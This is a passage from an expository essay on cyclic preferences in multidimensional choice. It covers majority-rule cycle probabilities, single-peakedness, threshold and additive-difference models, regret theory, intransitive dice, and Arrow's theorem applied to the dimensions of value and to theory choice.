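Adding rankings slightly raises the chance of a cycle. It is 6.9% with five random rankings and 7.5% with seven, according to figures collected in *An Analysis of Random Elections with Large Numbers of Voters* (Harrison-Trainor, 2020). As the number of rankings grows, the chance approaches 8.8%, a limit that Georges-Théodule Guilbaud first calculated in 1952.

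The results of the three comparisons are not independent, because each ranking is transitive. If a random ranking puts A above B, the chance that it also puts B above C is only one third. A cycle is therefore less likely than it would be with independent comparisons, where the chance would be 25% because two of the eight possible combinations of results are cycles.

*Probabilistic Aspects of Voting, Intransitivity and Manipulation* (2020) gives a formula for the chance of a cycle. The comparison of A with B scores +1 if A wins and −1 if B wins, and the comparisons of B with C and of C with A are scored the same way. If e is the average product of two of these scores, the chance of a cycle is (1 + 3e)/4. For a single ranking, e is −1/3 and the chance is zero. For the majority of three rankings, e is −7/27 and the chance is 5.6%. As more rankings are added, e rises towards −0.216 and the chance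 towards 8.8%. Majorities therefore keep some of the transitivity of the individual rankings, but less of it as the number of rankings grows.

The chance that no option beats all the others depends much more on the number of options than on the number of rankings. The table shows this chance, based on Harrison-Trainor's figures.

| Options | 3 rankings | 5 rankings | Limit for many rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
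| 3 | 5.6% | 6.9% | 8.8% |
| 4 | 11.1% | 13.9% | 17.5% |
| 6 | 20.2% | 25.1% | 31.5% |
| 8 | 27.1% | 33.4% | 41.5% |

These figures leave out cycles among options that all lose to a single winner, so cycles of some kind are even more common. With three rankings, each set of three options has a 1 in 18 chance of forming a cycle. Ten options contain 120 such sets, which gives between six and seven cycles of three on average.

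An overall winner is unusual when there are very many options. Sauermann (2022), in *On the probability of a Condorcet winner*, shows that for three random rankings of n options, the chance of a winner is close to 2.78/√n when n is large. With a thousand options, the chance is below one in ten.

### Why real dimensions differ from random rankings

All these figures assume that an option's rank on one dimension is independent of its rank on another, but real dimensions are usually related. A larger flat tends to cost more and be further from the centre, and a well-made tool tends to be durable and pleasant to use.

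Majority rule can't produce a cycle if two of the three dimensions rank the options identically or in exactly opposite orders. If the two rankings are identical, they form the majority in every comparison, so the overall preference matches them. If they are opposite, they cancel out in every comparison and the third dimension decides. A cycle therefore requires every pair of dimensions to agree on some comparisons and disagree on others. In the philosophers example, any two dimensions agree on just one of the three comparisons.

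A shop has little reason to stock a product that is worse than another in every respect, and excluding menus with such products makes a cycle more likely. Of the 216 combinations, 102 contain no option that loses to another on all three dimensions. These include all 12 cycles, so the chance of a cycle in such a menu is 11.8%, about twice the 5.6% for all 216 combinations.

Sauermann also works out the highest possible chance of a cycle when rankings are drawn independently from the same distribution. For three rankings of three options, it is 2/9, or 22%, which is higher than for uniformly random rankings. This happens when each ranking is equally likely to be A ≻ B ≻ C, B ≻ C ≻ A or C ≻ A ≻ B, with no other ranking possible. Other departures from uniform randomness make cycles less likely. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, even small systematic departures can lower the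 chance significantly in large electorates.

Zwicker (2018), in *Cycles and Intractability in a Large Class of Aggregation Rules*, describes what these cases have in common. The margins by which options beat each other can always be split into two parts, one that runs in cycles and one that reflects differences in overall strength. A cycle appears only where the cyclic part is larger. If one option is well ahead on most dimensions, differences in strength will outweigh any cyclic tendency. In the philosophers example, each philosopher wins one comparison and loses one by the same margin, so there are no differences in strength to outweigh the cyclic part. For large electorates, *The Probability of Intransitivity in Dice and Close Elections* (2018) finds that cycles become more likely when every pairwise vote is close to a tie.

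How often an agent meets a cycle depends on its options, so no single percentage applies to agents in general. Cycles are rare when an agent chooses among a few options and one of them is good all round, but likely when it compares many options that are about equally good and have different strengths.

### How far the cycles can go

McGarvey (1953), in *A Theorem on the Construction of Voting Paradoxes*, proved that majority rule can produce any pattern of pairwise preferences, given enough rankings. The construction uses two rankings for each pair. If X should beat Y, the first ranking puts X first, Y second and all the other options below them in any order. The second reverses the order of the other options and puts X and Y, in that order, at the bottom. The two rankings disagree about every pair except X and Y, so together they give X a lead of two over Y and leave every other pair tied.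 Doing this for each pair produces the whole pattern.

For n options, this takes up to n(n − 1) rankings, or 90 for ten options. *Tournaments determined by three and five voters* (2026) reports that Richard Stearns reduced the number to n + 2 in 1959, and that the minimum grows only in proportion to n/log n.

A fixed number of dimensions cannot produce every pattern. Three rankings can produce every pattern without ties on up to seven options, but not every pattern on eight. In *Tournaments not inducible by five voters*, Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan (2026) used a computer search to show that five rankings can produce every such pattern on up to twelve options. Some patterns on 22 options require more than five rankings. A pattern's majority dimension is the smallest number of rankings that produces it by majority rule. Order dimension is the counterpart under the unanimity rule.

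If an agent may use any number of dimensions, no set of pairwise preferences could refute the hypothesis that it uses majority rule. The hypothesis that it uses majority rule over three dimensions can be refuted, but testing it may be difficult. Brandt and Frank proved that deciding whether three rankings can produce a given pattern of pairwise preferences is NP-complete, which means there is probably no efficient method that works for every pattern.

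When options have several features that vary continuously, majority-rule cycles can include almost every option. McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, showed that there is generally a path between almost any two options in which a majority prefers each option to the one before. He assumed only that every voter has a continuous utility function and that no two voters' preferences coincide, even locally.

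Suppose an agent scores options on three dimensions, every combination of scores is available, and the agent starts with an option that scores (5, 5, 5).

| Step | New option | Better than the last one on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (6, 6, 0) | dimensions 1 and 2 |
| 2 | (7, 1, 1) | dimensions 1 and 3 |
| 3 | (0, 2, 2) | dimensions 2 and 3 |

The agent prefers each new option to the one before, but after three steps it has something worse than (5, 5, 5) on every dimension. Three such steps can lead from any combination of scores to any other. The first step raises two scores and lowers the third as far as necessary. The second raises one of the high scores further and brings the other two to just below their final values. The third raises those two to their final values and moves the remaining score to its own.

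So whoever chooses the sequence of offers can lead the agent to almost any option. The dean could get Mr S. to choose any of the three contracts by setting the order of comparison, but none of those contracts was worse than another in both rank and salary. Here the agent can end up worse off on every dimension it cares about, even without paying a fee. The result does not mean that an agent will make such a series of choices when nobody is arranging the offers. It also depends on a wide range of options, and an agent with a short fixed menu may have no such sequence available.

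### Conditions that exclude cycles

The economist Duncan Black rediscovered majority cycles in the 1940s and looked for a way to avoid them. According to *Black's Single-Peakedness Condition*, the answer came to him in a flash of insight. Rankings are single-peaked if we can arrange the options in a line so that, in every ranking, options are placed lower the further they are from the top choice in either direction. Black proved that majority rule produces no cycles when rankings are single-peaked.

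Suppose someone is choosing between laptops with screens of 11, 13, 15 and 17 inches, which are otherwise the same.

| Dimension | Ranking by screen size |
|---|---|
| Portability | 11 ≻ 13 ≻ 15 ≻ 17 |
| Readability | 17 ≻ 15 ≻ 13 ≻ 11 |
| Comfort on the lap | 13 ≻ 15 ≻ 11 ≻ 17 |

Each dimension has a single peak along the line of screen sizes. The peaks are at 11, 13 and 17 inches, and the laptop at the middle peak, 13 inches, wins. It beats any larger laptop because it ranks higher on the two dimensions that peak at 11 and 13 inches, and it beats the 11-inch laptop because it ranks higher on the two that peak at 13 and 17 inches. The full majority ranking is 13 ≻ 15 ≻ 11 ≻ 17, which is transitive even though portability and readability rank the laptops in opposite orders.

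The philosophers cannot be arranged in this way, because the one in the middle of the line must not come last on any dimension and each of them comes last on one. C is last for depth, A for elegance and B for funniness.

Single-peakedness is plausible when options differ in one feature, such as size or temperature, and each dimension favours a certain amount of it. Caplin and Nalebuff (1991), in *Aggregation and Social Choice*, point out that Black's guarantee of a winner fails when candidates differ in more than one respect. They prove that, under certain conditions, no other option can win a 64% majority against the average voter's favourite. This result is of little help to an agent that compares options on three dimensions, because any two of them already form a 67% majority.

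Rankings that are only mostly single-peaked can still produce cycles. In the philosophers example, if we put B in the middle of the line, the depth and elegance rankings are single-peaked and only the funniness ranking is not. But partial agreement makes cycles less likely. *Partial Single-Peakedness* describes simulations from 1969 in which the political scientist Richard Niemi found that the majority preference was transitive more often when a larger share of the rankings were single-peaked.

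Amartya Sen found a weaker condition in 1966, called value restriction. It requires every set of three options to include one that never comes first among the three, one that never comes in the middle, or one that never comes last. Single-peaked rankings satisfy it because the option in the middle of the line never comes last, but other rankings do too.

| Dimension | Ranking |
|---|---|
| Cost | bicycle ≻ petrol car ≻ electric car |
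| Emissions | bicycle ≻ electric car ≻ petrol car |
| Range | petrol car ≻ electric car ≻ bicycle |

Each option comes last on one dimension, so no arrangement of the options along a line makes these rankings single-peaked. But the bicycle is so unlike the cars that it always comes first or last, which satisfies Sen's condition. Majority rule gives bicycle ≻ petrol car ≻ electric car, with no cycle.

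Value restriction prevents cycles because any two majorities share at least one dimension. Suppose there were a cycle X ≻ Y ≻ Z ≻ X. Some dimension would be in both the majority for X over Y and the majority for Y over Z, so it would rank the options X ≻ Y ≻ Z. By the same reasoning, a second dimension would rank them Y ≻ Z ≻ X, and a third Z ≻ X ≻ Y. Each option would then come first on one dimension, in the middle on another and last on the remaining one, which value restriction forbids.

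With exactly three dimensions and no ties, the condition is also necessary. If it fails for some set of three options, each option must rank first, second and third among them exactly once, and the only rankings that fit this pattern produce a cycle. With more dimensions, the condition can fail without producing a cycle. If two further dimensions ranked the philosophers A ≻ B ≻ C, each philosopher would still take every position in at least one dimension, but A would beat both of the others and B would beat C.

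## How thresholds and distorted differences produce cycles, even with two dimensions

Majority rule needs at least three dimensions to produce a cycle, but an agent that treats large differences differently from small ones can form a cycle with only two. Handfield's *Essentially Comparative Value does not Threaten Transitivity* demonstrates this with an invented relation, "more ertnog than". If two objects differ in height by two inches or more, the taller one is more ertnog. Otherwise, the heavier one is.

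| Object | Height (inches) | Mass (pounds) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 11 | 5 |
| B | 12 | 4 |
| C | 13 | 3 |

A is more ertnog than B because their heights are close and A is heavier. B is more ertnog than C for the same reason. But C is two inches taller than A, so C is more ertnog than A.

People can end up with preferences like this too. Muñoz discusses Larry Temkin's example of a homeowner who is thinking of installing a fireplace.

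| Option | Cost | Comfort |
|---|---|---|
| No fireplace | $0 | none |
| Basic fireplace | $800 | medium |
| Better fireplace | $1,100 | high |

She prefers the better fireplace to the basic one, because the extra comfort is worth more than $300 to her. She prefers the basic fireplace to none, because its comfort is worth more than $800 to her. But she prefers no fireplace to the better one, because she thinks $1,100 is too much to spend on any amount of fireside comfort. No additive rule could produce these preferences. If having the basic fireplace rather than none is worth more than $800, and upgrading to the better one is worth more than another $300, then under an additive rule the better fireplace must be worth more than $1,100.

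### The threshold rule

Both cycles can come from a threshold rule, where one dimension determines the choice if the options differ on it by at least a certain amount, and another dimension determines it otherwise. The homeowner behaves as if choosing by cost when the costs differ by at least, say, $1,000, and by comfort when they differ by less. Mr S. did the same with salary and rank.

This rule is called a lexicographic semiorder. A semiorder is a ranking in which small differences don't count, like the drinker's ranking of the coffee cups. If the threshold is zero, any difference on the first dimension decides the choice, and the rule becomes an ordinary lexicographic preference, which is transitive.

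Whether the rule produces a cycle depends on how the options are spaced. If all of them are within the threshold of one another, the second dimension decides every comparison, and the preferences are transitive. If every two of them differ by at least the threshold, the first dimension decides every comparison, and they are transitive again. A cycle requires a mixture of the two, with a series of small sacrifices on the first dimension that add up to a large one. (Philosophers use longer chains of this kind, called spectrum arguments, to question whether "better than" is transitive.)

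Muñoz notes that the threshold must also apply to the difference between two options, not to the level of each. Suppose the homeowner had a fixed budget of $1,000 and chose by comfort within it. Her preferences would be transitive, because she would prefer the basic fireplace to none, and either of these to the better fireplace, which she couldn't afford.

### Why ignoring small differences seems reasonable

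Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, imagines an employer who cares much more about intelligence than about experience. Because intelligence tests are not perfectly reliable, she hires the applicant with the higher IQ score only if the scores differ by more than three points. Otherwise she treats the two as equally bright and hires the more experienced one. If three applicants have scores of 120, 123 and 126, and six, four and two years of experience respectively, she prefers the first to the second and the second to the third, but the third to the first.

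Each comparison is sensible, because a three-point lead could easily be a measurement error and a six-point lead is less likely to be one. But the six-point lead she acts on is the sum of the two three-point leads she ignored.

However, the unreliability of scores doesn't justify ignoring small differences altogether. A three-point lead is some evidence, though weak, that one applicant is brighter. If ability and measurement error are both normally distributed, and the error has the same spread for everyone, the best estimate of the real difference between two applicants is a fixed fraction of the difference in their scores. The employer could therefore allow for the unreliability by giving IQ less weight in an additive rule, which never produces a cycle. A better defence of the threshold is that it saves her from having to decide how many years of experience a point of IQ is worth.

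Ignoring small differences can cost a buyer money. Tversky describes someone buying a compact car for $2,089. The buyer accepts the salesman's offer of power steering, which brings the price to $2,167, because the difference seems negligible. He then adds a radio for $47 and power brakes for $64, and continues until the car costs $2,593. At that point he may prefer the plain car, since he would not pay $504 for all the accessories together. The salesman can profit from this without a money pump by offering the accessories one at a time.

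### The additive-difference model

Cycles of this kind don't require a sharp threshold, or an agent that ignores anything. Tversky proposed a general model in which the agent compares two options on each dimension, converts each difference into an advantage or disadvantage, and adds these up. With n dimensions,

X ≽ Y exactly when φ₁(u₁(X) − u₁(Y)) + … + φₙ(uₙ(X) − uₙ(Y)) ≥ 0.

Here uᵢ(X) is option X's score on dimension i, and the function φᵢ determines how much a difference on that dimension counts. Each φᵢ is continuous and increasing, and φᵢ(−d) = −φᵢ(d), so X's advantage over Y is as large as Y's disadvantage against X. Swapping X and Y therefore only reverses the sign of the sum, so at least one of X ≽ Y and Y ≽ X must hold. The preferences are always complete, but they may not be transitive.

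The shape of φ distinguishes the rules discussed so far.

| Rule | How a difference d counts |
|---|---|
| Additive rule | φᵢ(d) = wᵢd, a fixed weight times the difference |
| Majority rule | φᵢ(d) is 1, 0 or −1, depending only on the sign of d |
| Threshold rule | φ₁(d) is zero below the threshold, and above it outweighs everything else |

Under the additive rule, the sum is X's weighted total minus Y's. The functions for the other two rules have jumps and flat stretches, so they are limiting cases of the model, but continuous functions can approximate them as closely as one likes.

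The model can reproduce the homeowner's cycle without a threshold. Suppose she scores the three options 0, 70 and 90 for comfort and uses the differences between these scores unchanged. She measures cost in hundreds of dollars but squares the differences, so large ones count disproportionately more.

| Comparison | Comfort | Cost | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic fireplace over none | +70 | −64 | +6 |
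| Better fireplace over basic | +20 | −9 | +11 |
| No fireplace over better | −90 | +121 | +31 |

All three sums are positive, so her preferences form a cycle, even though she used all the information in every comparison. A difference of $1,100 counts for 121, while differences of $800 and $300 together count for only 73.

### Tversky's theorem

Tversky proved exactly when the model guarantees transitivity. He assumed that scores vary continuously and that options exist with whatever combinations of scores the argument needs. The answer depends on the number of dimensions:

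- With one dimension, preferences are always transitive.
- With two, they are transitive if and only if φ₁(d) = φ₂(td) for some positive number t.
- With three or more, they are transitive if and only if every φᵢ is linear, as in the additive rule.

One dimension can't produce a cycle because φ is increasing, so the agent always prefers the option with the higher score. The condition for two dimensions means that the agent distorts differences in the same way on both, apart from a change of units, so the distortion doesn't affect which option the agent prefers. For example, if the homeowner squared differences in both cost and comfort, the larger difference would still be larger after squaring, so she would choose as if she had squared neither. Her preferences form a cycle because she distorts only cost.

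To see why the condition is necessary, suppose an agent is indifferent about giving up *a* points on one dimension to gain *b* points on the other. If it makes this trade twice, transitivity requires it to be indifferent about giving up 2*a* points for 2*b*. The same reasoning applies to every multiple and fraction of the trade, so the rate of exchange must be the same for large and small differences.

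With three dimensions, even distorting differences in the same way on every dimension causes cycles. *A Tailor-Made Test of Intransitive Choice* (Baillon, Bleichrodt and Cillo, 2013) uses options with this pattern of scores.

| Option | Dimension 1 | Dimension 2 | Dimension 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 4 |

A is two points ahead of B on one dimension and one point behind on each of the other two. B compares with C in the same way, and so does C with A. If φ magnifies large differences, so that φ(2) is more than twice φ(1), then A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A. Squaring, for instance, gives the winner of each comparison a net advantage of 4 − 1 − 1 = 2. If φ(2) is less than twice φ(1), the cycle runs the other way. Majority rule is an extreme case of this, since it counts a lead of two points the same as a lead of one. The agent is indifferent between all three options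 only when φ(2) is exactly twice φ(1).

The same construction works with a lead of a + b points on one dimension and deficits of a and b on the other two. To avoid a cycle, the agent must therefore have φ(a + b) = φ(a) + φ(b) for all a and b, and the only continuous functions with this property are linear. This argument uses the same φ for all three dimensions. Avoiding cycles already requires that, apart from a change of units, because two options can be equal on any one dimension, so the condition for two dimensions applies to each pair of dimensions.

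The theorem guarantees a cycle somewhere among the possible options, but an agent may never face the options that form it. With a mild distortion, cycles occur only among options that are nearly tied. If φ(d) = d^1.1 for positive differences, each option in the table wins by only 0.14, and raising each of A's scores by 0.1 breaks the cycle. If the agent squares differences instead, the cycle remains after the same change.

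### States of the world as dimensions

The model also applies to uncertain outcomes, with each possible state of the world as a dimension. X ≽ Y exactly when the sum of pₛφ(u(Xₛ) − u(Yₛ)) over all states is at least zero, where Xₛ is what option X yields in state s and pₛ is the probability of that state. If φ is linear, this is expected utility. Tversky's theorem implies that, with three or more states, expected utility is the only version that guarantees transitivity.

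Regret theory has this form. David Bell proposed it in 1982, as did Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden in separate work. A person compares what she gets with what the other option would have given her in the same state, and φ measures how much the difference matters to her. She is regret-averse if large differences matter disproportionately to her.

Baillon and colleagues' options were gambles of this kind. The three dimensions are equally likely states, and the scores are steps on a scale of utility. A regret-averse person prefers A to B because the prospect of being two steps behind with B in the first state outweighs the prospect of being one step behind with A in either of the others. She prefers B to C and C to A for the same reason. The person in Bar-Hillel and Margalit's example of regret had the opposite attitude, and her cycle corresponds to a φ that shrinks large differences.

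With only two equally likely states, regret can't cause a cycle, because the distortion is the same in both states and cancels out.

The economist Peter Fishburn's non-transitive utility theory, also from 1982, is more general. It replaces φ(u(x) − u(y)) with a function ψ(x, y) of the two outcomes, which need not depend on a difference in utility. The main restriction is that ψ(x, y) = −ψ(y, x), so swapping the outcomes reverses the sign. A person's feelings about getting $100 instead of $50 can then vary independently of her feelings about any other pair of amounts.

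Other theories explain the same cycles by proposing that people neglect dimensions on which two options look similar. Most of these theories set a threshold for similarity, but a later model by Loomes treats it as a matter of degree. Suppose gamble A's advantage over B is twice as large as B's advantage over A, but half as likely. Under expected utility, these two ratios balance exactly. In Loomes's model, the person exaggerates the ratio between the sizes of the advantages, so she prefers A to B. For the same reason, she prefers B to C and C to A.

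All these theories start from comparisons between two options, and it is not obvious how to extend them to three. If a person's preferences cycle, none of the three options is best. Loomes and Sugden (1987) raise this problem for regret theory in *Some implications of a more general form of regret theory* and propose a generalisation to larger sets of options.

### Intransitive dice

The simplest distortion is to ignore the size of the differences and choose whichever option will probably turn out better. This is majority rule with states of the world in place of voters, each weighted by its probability. *Predictably intransitive preferences* (Butler and Pogrebna, 2018) illustrates it with a fund manager who rewards brokers for picking the portfolio that earns the most. We can represent the paper's three portfolios as dice whose faces show earnings in millions of dollars.

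| Die | Faces |
|---|---|
| A | 4, 4, 4, 4, 1, 1 |
| B | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 |
| C | 5, 5, 2, 2, 2, 2 |

When two of the dice are rolled together:

- A beats B whenever A shows 4, which has probability 2/3.
- B beats C whenever C shows 2, which also has probability 2/3.
- C beats A if C shows 5, or if C shows 2 and A shows 1. The probability is 1/3 + (2/3 × 1/3) = 5/9.

So each die will probably lose to one of the others, though all three average 3. The mathematicians Hugo Steinhaus and Stanisław Trybuła described this paradox in 1959 and applied it to testing the strength of steel bars. A random bar of type A can have a better than even chance of being stronger than one of type B, with the same true of B over C and C over A.

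The cycle disappears when all three dice are rolled at once. C wins whenever it shows 5, with probability 1/3. A wins if it shows 4 and C shows 2, with probability 4/9. B wins in the remaining 2/9 of cases. A broker who must beat both other portfolios should therefore choose A, even though C would probably beat A head to head. Pairwise comparisons do not settle this choice because they leave out how often each die beats both others.

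Butler and Pogrebna argue that preferring the probable winner can be sensible, since businesses offer incentives for winning. But, as with the bets on runners, a broker who is paid only for winning does not have cyclic preferences. The preferences are cyclic, and harder to defend, when someone receives the amount on the die and still prefers the probable winner. If A's 1s were changed to 3s and C's 5s to 5,000,000s, she would choose A over C, because A would win two times out of three.

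### Scoring options whole or dimension by dimension

Tversky distinguishes two ways of comparing options. An agent can score each option as a whole and then compare the scores, or it can compare the options on each dimension and then combine the results. The first method gives a transitive ranking as long as each option keeps the same score in every comparison, because the order of numbers is transitive. The score can be a sum, a product or an overall impression. The second method gives a transitive ranking only if comparing some set of fixed scores would produce the same ranking.

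The second method is often easier. Judging which of two applicants is more intelligent is simpler than judging how much intelligence and emotional stability are worth together. If one option is better on every dimension, a direct comparison makes this obvious. An agent can also cancel differences that are roughly equal. Someone choosing between two houses may decide that one's better style offsets the other's better location, and then consider only whether the larger house is worth its higher price. But treating roughly equal differences as equal has the same risk as ignoring small ones, since the errors can add up over several comparisons.

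The method people use may depend on how they receive the information. Tversky suggests that voters are more likely to score each candidate as a whole if the candidates give separate speeches on all the issues, and to compare them dimension by dimension if the candidates debate one issue at a time.

Like Bar-Hillel and Margalit, he thinks the effort saved can justify a method that sometimes produces cycles. But he points out that anyone using such a shortcut assumes nobody has designed the options to exploit it. That is reasonable for many choices, but not for a car salesman's list of accessories.

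An agent can still compare options directly and avoid cycles if she compares them all with the same reference point. Each option then has a single score, its advantage over the reference. If the homeowner compares everything with having no fireplace, the basic fireplace scores +6 and the better one −31, so she ranks them basic ≻ none ≻ better. But the ranking depends on the reference. If she uses the basic fireplace as the reference, she gets better ≻ basic ≻ none, and if she uses the better one, she gets none ≻ better ≻ basic. Each ranking is transitive, but each reverses a different one of her three original preferences, and her way of comparing fireplaces gives her no basis for choosing a reference.

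## Arrow's theorem for dimensions, and what each aggregation rule gives up

The homeowner could avoid her cycle only by picking an arbitrary reference point. A better aggregation rule would always produce an ordering without such a choice. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow studied the corresponding problem in voting and proved that no rule for combining voters' preferences satisfies a short list of modest-looking conditions.

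### Arrow's conditions

D’Ambrosio and Hedden, in *Multidimensional Adjectives*, restate the theorem with dimensions in the place of voters. A rule takes a complete and transitive ranking of the options from each dimension and returns an overall preference. It uses only the rankings, so it ignores how much deeper one philosopher is than another, and whether a lead in depth is larger than a lead in elegance. Arrow's conditions then become:

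| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | The rule gives a result for every combination of rankings. |
| Ordering | The result is always complete and transitive. |
| Weak Pareto | If X is better than Y on every dimension, then X ≻ Y. |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | How X ranks against Y overall depends only on how each dimension ranks X against Y. |
| Non-dictatorship | No single dimension is such that X ≻ Y whenever X is better on it. |

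If there are at least three options and a finite number of dimensions, no rule satisfies all five.

### Why the conditions clash

A group of dimensions is decisive if X ≻ Y whenever every dimension in the group ranks X above Y, however the other dimensions rank them. Weak Pareto makes the group of all dimensions decisive. The proof shows that any decisive group of two or more contains a smaller decisive group. Repeating this step leads to a single decisive dimension, which is a dictator.

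Muñoz's three philosophers illustrate the step. Depth ranks them A ≻ B ≻ C, elegance ranks them B ≻ C ≻ A, and funniness ranks them C ≻ A ≻ B. Suppose depth and elegance together are decisive. Both rank B above C, so B ≻ C overall. By completeness, there are two possibilities for A and C:

- If A ≻ C, depth has prevailed alone, because elegance and funniness both rank C above A.
- If C ≽ A, then B ≻ C ≽ A, so B ≻ A by transitivity. Elegance has prevailed alone, because depth and funniness both rank A above B.

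Suppose it was depth. By independence, the overall ranking puts A above C whenever depth does and the other two dimensions oppose it. To extend this to A and B, suppose depth ranks A ≻ C ≻ B and the other dimensions put C above both A and B. Then the overall ranking has A ≻ C because depth prevails, and C ≻ B by weak Pareto, so A ≻ B by transitivity. This holds however the other dimensions rank A against B, so by independence the overall ranking puts A above B whenever depth does. Similar steps cover the remaining pairs. Unrestricted domain ensures that the rule gives a result in every case used in the proof.

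### Whether the theorem applies within one agent

The philosopher Susan Hurley objected in 1985 that unrestricted domain is out of place when the rankings come from values instead of voters. A voter may come to prefer B to A, but the ranking of two given distributions of income by a value such as equality is fixed, and could differ only if the distributions were different. An agent therefore does not need a rule that covers every combination of rankings.

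In *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types*, Hedden and Nebel (2024) give several replies to Hurley. An agent may not know how her options rank until she has examined them, so she may want a rule that works whatever she finds. This was also Arrow's reason for the condition. Options are also often less specific than Hurley assumes, since a country, for example, can hold fairer elections without becoming a different country.

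Their most important reply is that the theorem has versions with a single, fixed set of rankings. Robert Parks proved one in 1976, as did Murray Kemp and Yew-Kwang Ng separately. These versions rely on variety among the options instead of changes in the rankings, and on neutrality instead of independence. Neutrality means that if every dimension ranks X against Y just as it ranks Z against W, the overall ranking of X against Y must match that of Z against W. If depth prevails alone on A against C, it must also prevail alone on every pair with the same pattern of rankings.

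Bouyssou and Pirlot (2002), in *Ordinal aggregation and strict preferences for multi-attributed alternatives*, prove a related result about an agent who prefers X to Y if the dimensions favouring X are together more important than those favouring Y. The result assumes that each dimension has at least three levels and that every combination of levels is a possible option. If the agent's strict preferences are transitive, some group of dimensions forms an oligarchy. The agent always prefers an option that is better on every dimension in the group. Each of these dimensions also has a veto, meaning that the agent never prefers an option that is worse on that dimension. The proof keeps the agent's ranking of levels on each dimension fixed.

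So the dispute is now about neutrality, which is hard to defend for voters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) describes a transfer from rich Peter to poor Paul, and another from poor Peter to rich Paul. Peter opposes both transfers and Paul favours both, so neutrality requires the same verdict on taking from the rich and taking from the poor. Hedden and Nebel answer that this only shows that people's preferences aren't all that matters, and that once a list of dimensions includes everything that matters, nothing is left to justify treating the two cases differently.

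Hurley had anticipated a reply like this. She described a theory that maximises total welfare unless someone would fall below a minimum, in which case equality counts for more. In her view, the minimum changes the weights of the existing values but is not itself a further value. Hedden and Nebel would add a dimension for the number of people below the minimum. But they concede that this dimension depends on the others, which restricts how freely scores can vary, and the single-profile theorems require scores to vary freely enough.

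Hurley's objection is therefore stronger against the original theorem than against its successors. But neutrality has another weakness when it applies to rankings alone, because, like majority rule, it ignores how far one option beats another on each dimension. An agent may know these margins and have good reason to use them.

### The dispute over theory choice

Philosophers of science have had the same argument about choosing between theories. Thomas Kuhn held that scientists judge theories by accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. He thought no neutral algorithm combines these criteria, because two scientists may weigh them differently and both be reasonable. Samir Okasha (2011) treated the five criteria as voters and concluded that the problem is worse than this. Kuhn thought there were many acceptable algorithms, whereas Arrow's theorem implies that there are none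 (Gaertner 2018, *Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem*).

Okasha prefers to avoid Arrow's impossibility result by using more information than rankings. A Bayesian, for example, multiplies a theory's prior probability by the probability the theory gives to the evidence. A theory with a prior of 0.3 that gives the evidence a probability of 0.5 scores 0.15, so it beats a theory with values of 0.6 and 0.2, which scores 0.12. Because both quantities are probabilities, their sizes are meaningful as well as their order. Jacob Stegenga objects that scientists have only rankings for most virtues of a theory in most cases of interest.

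Michael Morreau denies that the theorem applies. New data can change how well a theory fits, but a theory's simplicity is part of what it is, so no possible case reverses the ranking by simplicity. This is Hurley's objection limited to one dimension, which makes it less effective. Hedden and Nebel cite a result by Nguyen (2019) for cases where one dimension's ranking is fixed and the others can vary. Among any three options where the fixed dimension settles no pair, some other dimension settles every pair.

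Morreau himself showed that the single-profile theorems might sometimes apply to theory choice. But he doubts neutrality, because simplicity may deserve more weight in physics than in ecology. Hedden and Nebel reply that some deeper virtue common to both fields would explain such a difference. They don't say what that virtue is, so they have not yet resolved Morreau's doubt.

### What each rule gives up

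The philosophers' scores for depth, elegance and funniness are A = (10, 0, 1), B = (5, 2, 0) and C = (0, 1, 2). Each familiar aggregation rule gives up at least one of the theorem's conditions, and the rules give different results for these three philosophers.

| Rule | Result | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | no pair ranked | completeness |
| Majority | A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A | transitivity |
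| Depth first, then tie-breakers | A ≻ B ≻ C | non-dictatorship |
| Borda count | A ∼ B ∼ C | independence |
| Sum of scores | A ≻ B ≻ C | reliance on rankings alone |
| Median score | B ≻ A ∼ C | reliance on rankings alone |

Counting the gaps under the unanimity rule as ties keeps more of the ordering condition. Strict preference is still transitive, although indifference is not. But the philosopher Allan Gibbard showed that every rule with this weaker property has an oligarchy if it keeps Arrow's other conditions. Here the oligarchy includes every dimension, so any one of them can block a preference.

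A dictator is less objectionable among dimensions than among people, because ignoring elegance wrongs nobody. Marcel Weber proposes fruitfulness as a dictator for theory choice. But absolute priority is too extreme for most purposes, because an agent that puts depth first would accept any loss of elegance for the smallest gain in depth.

The Borda count gives each option points for its position on each dimension. With three options, first place earns two points, second place one and last place none. Each philosopher comes first, second and last once, so all three get 3 points. The rule always produces an ordering, and changing the units of a scale can't affect it. But how it ranks two options can depend on a third. Suppose we add a fourth philosopher, D = (3, 0.5, 0.5), so that first place earns three points. A, B and C get 5 points each, and D gets 3. If D's depth then rises to 7, D overtakes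 B on that dimension, and B drops to 4 points while A stays at 5. A now ranks above B, although neither philosopher has changed.

In elections, the best-known drawback of the Borda count is that voters can gain by misreporting their preferences. That problem doesn't arise with dimensions, but a salesman who knows that a buyer uses the rule could add options to the menu to make one product overtake another.

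### Why sums need exchange rates

Adding the scores gives 11 for A, 7 for B and 3 for C. If we multiply the scales for elegance and funniness by ten, as when we convert centimetres to millimetres, the totals become 20, 25 and 30, and the ranking reverses. The philosophers haven't changed, so we can't use a sum of raw scores to rank them until we know how the units compare.

The agent needs an exchange rate between dimensions. Suppose a point of elegance and a point of funniness are each worth k points of depth on the original scales. The totals are then 10 + k, 5 + 2k and 3k. The ranking is A ≻ B ≻ C if k is below 5 and C ≻ B ≻ A if k is above 5. If k is exactly 5, all three total 15. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Amartya Sen showed that measuring the size of differences within each person's utility is not enough to escape Arrow's result. The units must also be comparable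 between people, and likewise between dimensions.

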